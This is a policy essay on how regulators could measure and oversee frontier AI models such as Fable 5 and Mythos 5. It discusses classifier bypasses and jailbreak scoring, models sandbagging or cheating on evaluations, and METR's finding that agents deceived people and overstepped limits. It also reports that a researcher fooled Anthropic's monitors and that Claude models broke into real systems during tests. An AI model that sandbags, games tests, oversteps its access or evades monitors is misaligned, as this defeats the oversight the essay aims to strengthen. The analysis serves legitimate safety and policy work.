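The public has heard CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only second-hand. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI helped send the company back for further fixes. Both can be true, since safeguards may be the best in the industry and still too weak for a model this good at hacking. But if Anthropic is right about CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the government took Fable 5 off the market over a fault in protections that its own testers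 thought were very strong.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for this and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

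The threat also applies to other labs. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to cooperate with the voluntary testing in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

### Was it reasonable to bring Mythos 5 back first?

Anthropic relies on classifiers to keep the public from using Fable 5's hacking skills. Mythos 5's users had no cybersecurity safeguards to get past, so Amazon's bypass was irrelevant to that model, which Anthropic controls by choosing its customers. By June the government had lost confidence in the classifiers because of Amazon's bypass, and in Anthropic's choice of customers because of the Korean company.

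The second problem was much quicker to fix because officials could write their own list of trusted organisations. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every name on it was American. Repairing Fable 5 meant training a new classifier and then persuading several agencies that it worked. This explanation is partly a guess, since Lutnick wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the trusted partners, but it accounts for the sequence even if nobody thought Mythos 5 was the safer model.

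The shutdown also harmed the two groups of users to different degrees. Organisations that run critical infrastructure lost their best tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Most Fable 5 customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale, though Legion's complaint shows that some of them suffered badly.

The argument for the opposite order is that a failure of Mythos 5 would be worse. A dishonest employee or a stolen login at one of more than 100 partner institutions would immediately expose its full hacking ability, with no classifier to block misuse. The known failure of Fable 5 exposed work that Haiku could partly do. Fable 5 would be the greater danger only if a universal jailbreak, which could spread to a vast number of anonymous users, was likely to turn up soon. Nobody has published a good estimate of the chance of such a jailbreak or of a leak from a partner.

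On balance, it was reasonable to let vetted defenders get access first, because they had the most to gain and the government knew who they were. Keeping Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks is harder to defend on the public evidence. Dividing access by nationality was also a poor choice, because it cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and so was well placed to find the fault the government most feared.

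The controls also applied to named products rather than to the underlying weights. Between 26 and 30 June, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic did not need a licence to use Mythos 5 but did need one to use Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

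## What should a regulator measure in each version?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same weights, so their names are a poor guide to how dangerous either is. A regulator would learn more by measuring four quantities, most of which require looking at different versions.

A regulator should measure full capability on the strongest weights the company holds, with the safeguards off, to find the upper limit on the harm a model could do by any route. The regulator should measure reachable capability on the public version, focusing on what users couldn't already get from other tools. Exposure is who can use a model and for what. It matters most for the restricted version, where the company has to rely on its choice of customers for much of the protection that safeguards provide elsewhere. Conduct is what the model does when the company puts it to work, including whether it follows its instructions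 and reports its work honestly. The regulator should measure conduct on the internal model, which may be working on the company's own code and training systems.

| Quantity | Version to measure | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full capability | Strongest weights the company holds, safeguards off | Expert testing with a large computing budget |
| Reachable capability beyond other tools | Public version, safeguards on | Attempts to get past the safeguards; the same tasks on rival models |
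| Exposure | Every version, especially the restricted one | Customer lists, account records, permitted uses |
| Conduct | Internal model | Logs of its work, monitoring records, staff interviews |

### Why the public version can't show full capability

Several independent groups tried to score Fable 5 in June 2026, but its classifiers interfered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, every request fell back to Opus 4.8, so a score published under Fable 5's name would have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

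Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one that counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. If both figures describe the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

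Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though the safeguards had removed almost all the information it gave about the two subjects that worry governments most. A regulator who read only the overall figure would think the safeguards had not affected the measurement.

Another group, Artificial Analysis, counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's own. About 8% of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 ranked first on the blended score. That score is sensible for advising customers, who will get the same blend, but it is a bad estimate of what Fable 5's own weights can do.

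Testers could try to exclude the blended tasks. Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable outcomes, did this and reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes handing over to Opus 4.8 halfway through. Claude Code, the Anthropic tool used to run the tasks, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. But the classifiers had picked out science tasks, which may be harder or easier than the others, so the two rates can't be used to compare the models cleanly.

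The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning tests, didn't run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. A government with classified test questions would face the same problem.

Even a careful score for the public version goes out of date when the company adjusts its classifiers, as Anthropic did for biology in August. The score can rise or fall even if the model's weights stay the same. To measure full capability, a regulator needs the model without its classifiers, and only the company can provide that.

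### Did Fable 5 secretly limit AI researchers' work?

For a short time, Claude Fable 5 had hidden limits on its capabilities, which Anthropic had disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic first defended it as a way to avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms of use, then apologised.

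Some critics went further than the evidence. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote as though Fable 5 would secretly give weaker answers on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Goldman cites no case of this. The hidden limit applied only to building frontier models, and the much wider limits on biology came with a notice. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier AI research while restricting everyone else. The apology didn't settle this complaint, which remained true after the change, though users could now see the restriction.

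The 0.03% figure understates the problem for testers. In a general benchmark of 5,000 questions, the safeguard would be expected to weaken one or two answers, which wouldn't affect the score. In a benchmark of frontier AI engineering tasks, it could have weakened nearly all of them. With visible refusals, a tester can at least report that the measurement failed.

### When the model itself holds back

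Even with the classifiers switched off, a test can underestimate what a model can do, because the model may perform below its ability. Researchers call this sandbagging, and a model might do it if it recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when told they are ordinary product work and 40% when told they are a safety test. A tester who used only the safety-test instructions would underestimate the model's ability by a third. If the model didn't admit to holding back, the tester couldn't detect the error from the score.

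A model could probably recognise a government's tests easily, so a regulator would be wise to run the same task several times, describing it differently each time, and give most weight to the highest score the model earns without cheating.

"Honest" matters because models also cheat, which makes them look better than they are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the AI agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line.) So somebody has to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

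### How bad is a given jailbreak?

To measure reachable capability, the regulator should test the public version with everything switched on and see how much a determined user gains by getting past the safeguards. At the end of June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It is low if those tools can already do the same and high if the jailbreak would greatly speed up even an expert. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for. Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Discoverability is how easily someone can get the technique, so one already circulating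 online scores high.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would score low on capability gain, since much weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score low on breadth too. Discoverability is harder to judge, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass quickly but were specialists.

Anthropic's proposal gives no rule for combining the four scores. If a regulator added them, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gives users no new capability would get a moderate total and might trigger a response. Multiplying them makes more sense, because any jailbreak that adds no capability would then score zero.

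The scores also need regular updating. Capability gain falls when a rival releases a tool that can do the same thing. Discoverability can go from low to high within hours if somebody posts the technique. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. In such a case, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately. A regulator would want an earlier trigger, when capability gain and breadth are high but few people know the technique.

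### A worked example with invented numbers

Exposure and reachable capability together determine which version is the larger risk. Using invented numbers, suppose a company sells a public version to 10 million people and a restricted version, with the same weights but no safeguards, to 20,000 vetted people. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 in each group is malicious.

The public version then has an expected 100 malicious users and the restricted version has 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance of having any. A malicious user of the restricted version gets the model's full help immediately, while one using the public version must first bypass the safeguards. If more than 0.2% of the public version's malicious users succeed, it has more than 0.2 expected successful misusers and is therefore the larger risk.

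That threshold is very strict. Suppose each malicious user makes 100 independent attempts. To keep the share who ever succeed below 0.2%, the safeguards would have to let through fewer than about one attempt in 50,000. In practice, the company may ban the user long before the hundredth attempt. Even so, a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts could still leave the public version as the main concern, if the answers that get through are as dangerous as the full model's.

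A jailbreak often allows less harm than the full model would. If a narrow bypass allows only one-fiftieth as much, the threshold for *s*, the share of malicious users who succeed, rises from 0.2% to 10%. Of the four jailbreak criteria, capability gain and breadth affect how much harm each success does, while ease and discoverability affect how many people succeed. A universal jailbreak that spread online would be bad on all four, and *s* could jump from nearly zero to a large fraction within days. Even if the chance of that happening in a year were only 1%, and half the malicious users then used the jailbreak, *s* would average 0.5%, which is above the 0.2% threshold.

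If the one-in-100,000 figure is the same for both groups, it cancels out and the threshold is the ratio of their sizes. It probably differs between them, though. If vetting removes nine in ten malicious applicants, the threshold falls to 0.02% and the public version looks even worse. But vetted accounts are more valuable to steal, and if thieves and dishonest staff made misuse ten times as common among them, the threshold would rise to 2%.

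Weight theft can reverse the answer. A thief gets the full model with no safeguards and no account for the company to close. Assume a 1% chance of theft in a year. If the thieves publish the weights, all 100 malicious members of the public can use the model, so the risk adds 1% × 100 = 1 expected misuser. If a single state-backed group keeps the weights to itself, the risk adds only 0.01 expected misusers. But that group might do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary criminals, and weighting it by harm gives 1% × 1,000 = 10.

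| Risks set against the public version | Expected misusers, weighted by harm | Bypass rate above which the public version is worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted users only | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Vetted users, plus theft by people who publish the weights | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Vetted users, plus theft by one state-backed group | 10.2 | 10.2% |

Where the risk is theft of the model's weights, a regulator should assess the company's security before its classifiers. If both versions use the same weights, withdrawing the public version does not reduce this risk, because the company still holds the same file.

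The comparison also depends on who can use the stronger model. When Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 and gave partners Mythos Preview, which had different weights, the partners and the chance of theft accounted for nearly all the outside risk from the stronger model. A purely internal model has no outside users to count, but someone could still steal it, staff could misuse it, and it could do something harmful without anyone asking it to.

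### How does the model behave inside the company?

METR tried a way to measure this between 16 February and 16 March 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then published one report on all four.

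METR assessed companies at a set time instead of assessing models at launch. This matters because internal use can begin long before release. The assessment period covered the first three weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, well before the public announcement.

The report covers whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

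To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To assess motive, METR collected incidents and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

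Opportunity depends on the company's monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The models posed less risk than this suggests, because they did their hard thinking in text that monitors could read, whereas the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had covered the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

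METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust, and that this would become more plausible within months. The method seems well suited to a regulator, but the pilot's terms do not. A company could leave silently at any time until it approved METR's use of its information, so the public can't know whether another company started and dropped out. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor important to the main conclusions, partly because METR's work depends on good relations with the companies. A government that could require participation would have less reason to make these concessions.

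### Checking the company's own argument

A regulator could instead ask the company to argue that its models are safe, and then have outsiders look for flaws in the argument. In the August report, Anthropic makes such an argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all their behaviour, and that existing protections would probably prevent the kinds of misalignment it thinks more likely from causing a catastrophe.

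Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If they are right, the reassurance gets weaker with every stronger model, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse.

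Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would have produced it even when the risk was higher. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

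METR had far more information for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different dangers, so the extra access may not explain why METR challenged Anthropic on a threshold in the second. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have made that judgment from the public model.

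Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "audit" claims like these. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. For now, a regulator probably gets better evidence of models' conduct from records of what they have done in real work and in tests.

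Searching those records is a big job. In four incidents, Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. The safeguards were off, as is normal for such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The company found the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

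A regulator testing the finished Opus 4.6 could not have learned about the January incident. The case also shows that measuring full capability is risky and requires a properly sealed test system.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs' latest answer is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during development and internal use. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack grew out of a much earlier stage of development. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave differently. And many risks depend on how the company operates, such as whether its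 monitors cover every internal use, which no test of the model can reveal.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

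OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower, and covers four organisations with quite different jobs.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme as a whole but thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like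 contract work.

The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released, which are the easiest to learn about without Transluce.

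Access to people is limited too. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell evaluators what their evaluations have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

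These criticisms are fair if the programmes are judged against what Altman promised. But both programmes let outsiders study conduct where it happens, which buying a subscription does not. Their main weakness for a regulator is that the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

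### What a company could report between inspections

Inspectors can't observe everything, so a regulator also needs regular figures from the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of figures to report for any model that staff use for privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. The proposal applies even if customers can buy the same model, so a company couldn't avoid reporting on a model by selling a guarded version.

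Several items on the list help a regulator measure full capability. The company would describe how its internal models relate to its public ones, where their abilities differ sharply, and how they score on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research. It would also report what share of its internal computing goes to these models. That figure is useful because a model given extra computing when it is used can perform well beyond what its ordinary test scores suggest.

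For exposure, the company would say roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and which uses it forbids. For conduct, it would give more detail, including how long the models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors.

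Some of this information would help competitors or attackers if it were public. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They admit that a company would still have some reason to stay quiet, since the details might alarm a regulator. The company would also be reporting its own figures, so an inspector or embedded evaluator would still have to check a sample.

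One proposal is to report benchmark scores every 90 days or at each major update of an internal model, whichever comes first. The update trigger matters more because, at the faster pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company's models could gain about seven points on its capability index in 90 days, which is more than the average gap between its internal and public models.

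## What does the review of dangerous biological research show?

Biologists who take US government money need approval for certain dangerous experiments, whether or not they plan to publish the results. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab could not avoid review by keeping a model to itself. But the US system has had serious gaps since it began in 2012. For most of that time it relied on scientists to report their own work, covered only a short list of microbes, and had little power over privately funded research.

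Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Dual-use research of concern is the small part whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm.

### How a review works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) set out the basic procedure and took effect in September 2015. *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a guidance page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, explains the two-part test that triggered it. The researcher first checked whether the work directly involved any of 15 listed microbes and toxins in unweakened form. If it did, the next question was whether the work could reasonably be expected to have any of seven listed effects, such as making the microbe spread more easily or making a vaccine useless against it.

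For example, a virologist who wanted to find out which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals had to tell her university, because highly pathogenic bird flu was on the list of microbes and easier spread was on the list of effects. A committee there, called an institutional review entity, assessed the danger and worked with her on a plan to reduce it. Such a plan can change the design of the experiment, add security measures, or require tests of whether existing drugs still work, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The plan then needed approval from the agency paying for the work, often the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

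The committee and the funder considered other risks besides publication. Even if the virologist had promised to keep her results secret, she would have needed the plan, because the modified virus would have existed in her laboratory.

### From two lists to a ban

The lists came from an earlier policy, dated March 2012 and written during a dispute over whether to publish two bird flu experiments. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* describes that policy as a periodic federal review of government-funded work. The 2014 policy gave universities their own role in the review. ASPR, the preparedness agency in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explained that the government kept the lists short because many institutions had never done this kind of oversight.

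In late 2014 the government also stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger traits. NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2017 HHS followed the pause with a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made deadlier or more transmissible.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how the framework worked. NIH or another HHS funder had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a microbe. A panel of HHS officials then judged the proposal against eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question just as well, and gave the funder non-binding advice.

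A policy of May 2024 was meant to replace both procedures. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it vastly expanded the range of microbes and experiments needing review and put heavy new burdens on institutions. The policy's effective date was 6 May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until it was ready. NIH stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

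The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

| Policy | What triggers review | Who decides |
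| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents combined with one of seven effects | Institution's committee, then the funder |
| 2017 framework | Work reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Funder, after advice from an HHS panel |
| May 2024 | Much longer lists of agents and experiments | Institution's committee and the funder |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes is possible and could seriously harm society | Funder, after advice from a single government-wide body; no federal money for the most dangerous work |

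The ban is in force, but NIH had not yet started the new review in late November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, was still advising institutions to watch for that guidance. For now, no panel is reviewing the flagged projects, which remain under a freeze that began in 2025.

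### Four projects in about eight years

The HHS panel reviewed very few projects. By July 2025, NIH had referred four to it, according to GAO's 2026 audit. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. Two of the four dated from 2013, stopped during the funding pause, and resumed after the panel approved them in 2018.

In the same period, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 listed agents. Most had no reason to go to the panel, since studying a dangerous microbe doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Still, four is a small number, and it has at least three possible explanations. Experiments that make a microbe more dangerous may be rare, NIH may have failed to refer some, or researchers may have dropped the risky part before the panel saw it. NIH's infectious disease institute offers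 researchers that last option when its own committee flags a proposal.

If the third explanation is right, much of the framework's effect came from discouraging people, and a count of reviews understates that effect. GAO's evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. If GAO's summary is complete, though, none of the four projects went ahead exactly as first proposed, which shows that the panel didn't approve projects automatically.

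### What the reviews missed

GAO's main complaint in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some readers would take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but the institute that referred all the projects had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to err on the side of inclusion. HHS also kept the panel's membership secret, partly because officials had received threats, so GAO couldn't check whether the members had the right expertise. In December 2025, GAO's recommendations on both problems were still not implemented.

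A fixed list of controlled agents can also miss work closely related to what it covers. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about plans for an experiment that could enhance the virus behind COVID-19. The CDC responded by adding hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list. A year and a half later, researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains. The new entry did not cover it because the work used no material from the original SARS virus.

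The government learned of the first experiment because someone volunteered the information. Its rule then covered that experiment but not a closely related one. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* acknowledges that work outside the lists could also be of concern. Institutions could choose to review such work, but the federal government would not oversee it.

Institutions also reviewed their own research. Universities appointed their own committees, and a committee of NIH officials reviewed NIH's in-house research. Members of Congress introduced bills in March 2025 to create an independent board. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by setting up one review body for all agencies and requiring the government to publish its members' names. The policy also allows audits each year of up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work needs no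 review. A researcher who made one false statement would therefore have at most a one-in-four chance of being audited that year. If the false statement were discovered, both the researcher and the university could lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

Dropping the lists has made the scope harder to predict. The 2026 policy improves on "reasonably anticipated" by saying that experts must generally expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The frozen tuberculosis projects partly support their worries, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

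### Review before there is anything to publish

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview resembles a university committee's review of dangerous biological research, but it had no equivalent of the funder, an outsider who reads the plan and can refuse it.

Rules like those in biology would have required Anthropic, before giving staff access to Mythos Preview, to explain what the model might be able to do, who would use it and how the company would contain the risks. An outside reviewer could have used the 2017 criteria to ask whether there was a safer method. Perhaps fewer staff could have had access at first, or the model could have worked without permission to change the company's training code. These rules would have applied whether or not Anthropic ever planned to sell the model.

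The review of biological research also covers unforeseen results. EcoHealth Alliance, a research group, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses. The work fell outside the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that those viruses infected humans. When the group reported in the grant's second year that it had built hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the next year's award that the work had to stop if the hybrids grew faster than a set amount. The 2026 policy makes this approach general. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.

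Before a training run, an AI lab could agree to similar stopping points. For example, if a half-trained model passed a certain score on a hacking test, the lab would pause and notify the regulator. This would work better than a single review at the start, because a lab can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until after training.

### How far the comparison holds

A dangerous experiment creates two things that can get out, a microbe and the knowledge of how to make it. An internal model carries risks similar to both. Like the knowledge, its weights are information. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and it can't get the copy back. Like a microbe, the model can also do harm without anyone intending it, as when Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests.

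An escaped virus can copy itself from person to person, while stolen weights need powerful computers and somebody to run them. But a model can answer follow-up questions and help an unskilled user past each difficulty, whereas a paper gives every reader the same text, which many lack the skill to use. A good security plan for a laboratory therefore covers only part of what a regulator would want from an AI lab. The AI lab also has to control who can ask the model questions, including among its own staff.

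The biggest difference between reviewing an experiment and reviewing a model is how much the reviewer can foresee. Fifteen agents and seven effects make 105 combinations, and a committee can consider the few that apply to one experiment. A model's users can ask it almost anything, and no committee could approve their requests one by one. A list of forbidden subjects would also fail the way the CDC's list did, by missing a close relative of a listed danger.

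A regulator would have to review the model and the conditions of its use, and the model's measured abilities would trigger the review. This would reduce the vagueness that GAO and Lipsitch complained about, because a test score is easier to check than a forecast. Some vagueness would remain, because a model may perform below its ability on a test and somebody still has to decide which score counts as dangerous.

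Speed is another difficulty. The new biological review body should normally give its advice within 90 days. If a 90-day review of Mythos Preview had begun on 24 February, when staff got the model, it would have ended on 25 May, seven weeks after the public announcement and two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. The policy also allows for reviews within 30 days in emergencies or when the work is critical to national security. Even 30 days would be a long wait for a lab whose rivals are a month or two behind, so reviewers would have to start during training and work from partial results.

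Claims that no review is needed would be easier to check at AI labs than in biological research. NIH deals with hundreds of relevant projects a year at many institutions, so auditors can only sample them. A few companies produce the strongest AI models, and each gives its staff a major new one only every few months. A regulator could check every such claim, provided it knew the model existed.

### What could replace the condition on grants?

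Nearly all of this oversight depends on federal money. The researcher signs because the grant requires it, and the usual penalty is losing the grant. An AI lab funded by investors and paying customers has no such grant. The 2026 policy would also not cover the lab's internal models, because it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

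Federal oversight of biology also has trouble reaching privately funded research. In 2022, White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new statute. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the government's rules on screening synthetic DNA orders cover only federal grantees, and calls on Congress to extend them to everyone else.

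Government contracts could bring some oversight to AI labs' internal models without a new law. A university that takes federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report any privately funded gain-of-function work of concern each year. Federal agencies could similarly require a lab that sells them one model to submit all its internal models for review. A lab that made false statements under such a contract could face penalties for defrauding the government. But a lab could avoid the requirement if it stopped selling to the government, and labs with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stop.

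The Federal Select Agent Program is a better example to follow. GAO found that it is the only part of HHS oversight that covers privately funded laboratories. It applies to anyone who holds a listed microbe, regardless of who funds them. Holders must register, submit safety and security plans to inspectors, and let the government check the backgrounds of staff who handle the microbe.

An equivalent law for AI would apply to any company that trains or holds the weights of a model above a set level of ability. The company would have to register the model before staff used it, explain its plan for containing the risks, and admit inspectors. The law would need penalties that deter a company without grants, such as large fines, personal liability for executives who sign false statements, and an order to stop using the model internally. Setting the level would be hard because models improve quickly,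 so a level that covers only the strongest models this year could cover dozens next year.

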